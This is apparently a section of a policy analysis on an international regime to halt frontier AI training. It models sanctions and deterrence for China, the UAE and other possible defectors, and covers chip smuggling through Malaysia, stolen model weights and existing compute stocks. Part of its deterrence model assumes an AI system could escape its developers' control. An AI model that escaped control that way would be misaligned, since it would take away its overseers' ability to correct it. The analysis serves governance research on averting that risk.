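Middlemen are the suppliers most likely to sell outside the regime, because Nvidia and TSMC have too much to lose. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If China joined the regime and stopped buying, these traders would lose their largest customer and have a strong incentive to find another.

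The United States might also exempt a friendly state. Freifeld connects the looser rules for the UAE with its growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The case resembles the waivers for Pakistan during the Afghan war. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that the Emirati company G42 can buy unlimited numbers of the best processors but must become an American company within nine months. American ownership would make it easier to cut off the data centers later, though critics fear that G42 will rent the computing power to China in the meantime.

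Such a coalition would be difficult to form. Forlini reported that, before their September meeting, neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested in a joint slowdown.

### A US-led coalition against China

If China defected, it would veto any UN sanctions, so the regime's members would have to rely on their own laws. Sanctions under those laws could still do serious damage. Epoch AI traced chips through Chinese and American industries and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shortages as the United States.

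China could retaliate by withholding supplies from American chipmakers, which buy more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). Even this small share matters because one missing chemical can stop a production line, as missing magnets stopped car plants in 2025.

The allies would also be risking more than the United States, which would be asking for their help. Bloomberg estimates that South Korea, Japan and the EU would each lose more than the United States in a Taiwan war, with South Korea losing more than three times as much. An embargo would do less damage but would probably divide the losses in a similar way.

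South Korea is the supplier most likely to defect. Its memory maker SK Hynix has large factories in China and was negotiating with Washington in October over licenses for their equipment, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US*. The United States could hurt those factories by refusing the licenses, as could China by seizing the buildings. The Dutch government would face a smaller version of the same problem with ASML.

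The coalition could reduce its suppliers' incentive to defect by buying what they no longer sold to China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no Western market can match China's scale alone, so allies need to pool their demand. Replacing those sales is easy during a chip shortage, when SK Hynix can sell its output elsewhere. It would become expensive in a slump, and a regime that limited large training runs might itself cause one.

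Delay would weaken this coalition further. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200s in recent months. With that many chips, a company could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft in about three days.

### A regime the United States refuses to join

If the United States refused limits that China, the European Union, Japan and others had agreed to, it would veto any Security Council sanctions. The members could best pressure it by cutting off supplies from the foreign factories that American AI companies depend on. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all stopped deliveries, American plants could replace only part of the lost supply.

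Those three are unlikely to do it. All of them rely on the United States for defense, and Taiwan and South Korea are earning more from it than ever. Taiwan's AI exports grew by 62 percent and South Korea's by 105 percent in the first two months of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, and American purchases of advanced AI products have tripled since 2023. The United States could also threaten secondary sanctions on any bank or company that enforced the embargo. European governments failed to protect their companies from such threats over Iran.

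An embargo that held would still be slow to matter. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the American stock stood still while everyone else's grew at that rate, the others would need

log(14.4 / 5.6) / log 3.3 ≈ 0.8 years

to draw level. But they would gain nothing over American developers by drawing level, because their own agreement would forbid them to train frontier models. The United States could meanwhile use its existing chips for runs far above any limit they had set.

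The newsletter essay *America First* claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore slow AI progress on its own. That claim is doubtful because Kimi K3 is four or five months behind the frontier. Still, according to Poleg, American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the computing power used to train the leading models in Epoch AI's database. A regime without the United States would mostly restrain China, which would have little reason to join.

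### Deterring the UAE and deterring China

Leaders hold back if *K* + *p* × *h* × *t* is greater than *s* × *V*, where *K* is the program's own cost. The numbers below are illustrative, and the amounts are shares of one year's national income.

| | UAE, facing both powers | China, facing a US-led coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sanctions, *p* | 80% | 60% |
| Harm per year, *h* | 10% | 4% |
| Years, *t* | 5 | 5 |
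| Program cost, *K* | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Expected cost | 40.7% | 12.3% |
| Chance of success, *s* | 5% | 50% |
| Value of success, *V* | 300% | 100% |
| Expected gain | 15% | 50% |
| Result | holds back | goes ahead |

The UAE depends on trade and finance, so a loss of 10 percent a year is plausible if both powers take part. For China, a severe loss might be 4 percent, slightly less than the value of its exports to the United States and the European Union.

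The UAE result depends mainly on *s*, the chance of success. To reverse the result, the chance of sanctions would have to fall from 80 percent to below 29 percent, or the value of success would have to rise above eight years' income. But *s* would only have to rise from 5 percent to 14 percent, and chips already in the country could do that. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that the first 200 megawatts of G42's Stargate UAE cluster should start operating this year. That would provide room for perhaps 100,000 such chips. If seizing them raised the chance of success to 30 percent, the expected gain would be 90 percent of a year's income, more than twice the expected cost. The coalition's ability to disable those chips therefore matters more than the size of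 its sanctions.

For China, the result depends mainly on *V*, the value its leaders place on success. With these numbers, the threat of sanctions works only if they value success at less than a quarter of one year's income. Even much harsher sanctions would barely deter them. If sanctions were certain, and every year for five years did as much damage as Bloomberg expects in the first year of a Taiwan war, the expected cost would be about 55 percent of a year's income, just above the expected gain of 50 percent. No coalition is likely to keep up such losses, which its own members would share. Even those sanctions would fail if China's leaders valued success at two years' income.

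To change the result for China, denial would have to cut the chance of success, *s*, from one-half to about one-eighth. China's own chip production makes that very hard.

### What leaders believe about frontier AI

How much a state values success depends on what its leaders believe about a technology that nobody has built yet. Goldstein and Salib write in Lawfare that winning an AI race might bring unassailable military dominance, and that coming second could mean annihilation if war followed. They regard the race as a mistake for that reason. But a leader who accepts their description of the stakes and still expects to win would value success at many years of national income, and would accept sanctions much as Bhutto accepted that Pakistanis might have to eat grass to get a nuclear bomb.

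Such a leader may be driven more by fear of coming second than by hope of winning. If so, proof that rivals have stopped would reduce *V* more than any threat could.

Fear of losing control of AI also reduces *V*. Suppose leaders expect a gain *G* if the system does what they want and a loss *L* if it escapes their control, and they put the chance of losing control at *q*. Then

*V* = (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

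In the Chinese example, suppose the gain is one year's income and the loss is ten years' income. If the leaders put the chance of losing control at 7 percent, *V* drops below a quarter of a year's income and the original sanctions are enough to deter them. If they saw no such risk, the coalition's sanctions would have to be more than four times as costly to deter them. Above about 9 percent, success has a negative value, so sanctions aren't needed.

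Fear of losing control deters a state only if holding back makes the disaster less likely. If China's leaders think the United States will build the same dangerous system anyway, they face much the same risk whether or not they stop, and *q* × *L* has little effect on their choice. This fear therefore supports a regime that includes both powers much more than one the United States has refused to join. A small state that thinks everyone else has stopped has the clearest reason to fear its own project.

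Companies can also discourage a government from restraint. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects AI companies outside the coalition to lobby against joining, because they would keep the profits from a stronger model while everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe. Leaders who hear mainly from those companies will probably overestimate *G* and underestimate *q*.

The hardest state to deter would be one that believes frontier AI is decisive and that its own engineers, unlike everyone else's, can control it. Sanctions and warnings would have little effect on that government, so the coalition would have to rely on denying it the means to build the AI.

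### Could two powers shut out everyone else?

MIRI claims that the two powers and their close allies could keep outsiders from making state-of-the-art AI hardware. This holds for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, none of which can make an advanced chip. But it depends heavily on the allies taking part. If South Korea stayed outside, Samsung's factories could run for some time on the machines and materials they already had.

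Existing chips are a bigger problem for the claim than new ones. If a defector held 1 percent of the 3.6 million H100 equivalents outside the United States and China, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days. MIRI's team recognizes this danger and says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. It argues that economic pressure can make them join because most depend on the United States, China or both. The table supports this for the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea. Russia depends on China almost as heavily, but its leaders have accepted large losses before.

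The number of countries with large stocks of compute is also growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large data centers announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Developers may never build some of them, but any they finish before an agreement would add to what the coalition has to monitor, disable or buy back.

A defector could also start from a model someone else trained. Sberbank's downloadable GigaChat 4 takes up about 708 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it could run on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to that size unmonitored, even in member countries. In 100 days, the 290 H100s in the previous section's example could give such a model ten times the further training that the draft allows.

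A defecting state would get a better start by stealing a model than by downloading a publicly available one. When the halt began, the strongest models would still be on servers in American and Chinese data centers, and a spy who copied one would save the defector years of work. The coalition would have to delete those models or guard them for as long as the agreement lasted.

MIRI's draft lets its technical body lower the computing limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the governing council objects. That helps inside member countries as methods improve, but a defector would ignore the new limit.

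A state that obtains a copy of a model still needs experiments to learn how to build a better one, and with a few thousand aging chips it can run far fewer of them than today's leading companies do. A coalition of both powers could probably keep the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, which have no advanced chip plants, well behind where American companies would be without the halt. Those states could still run models close to the best that existed when the halt began, and slowly improve them.
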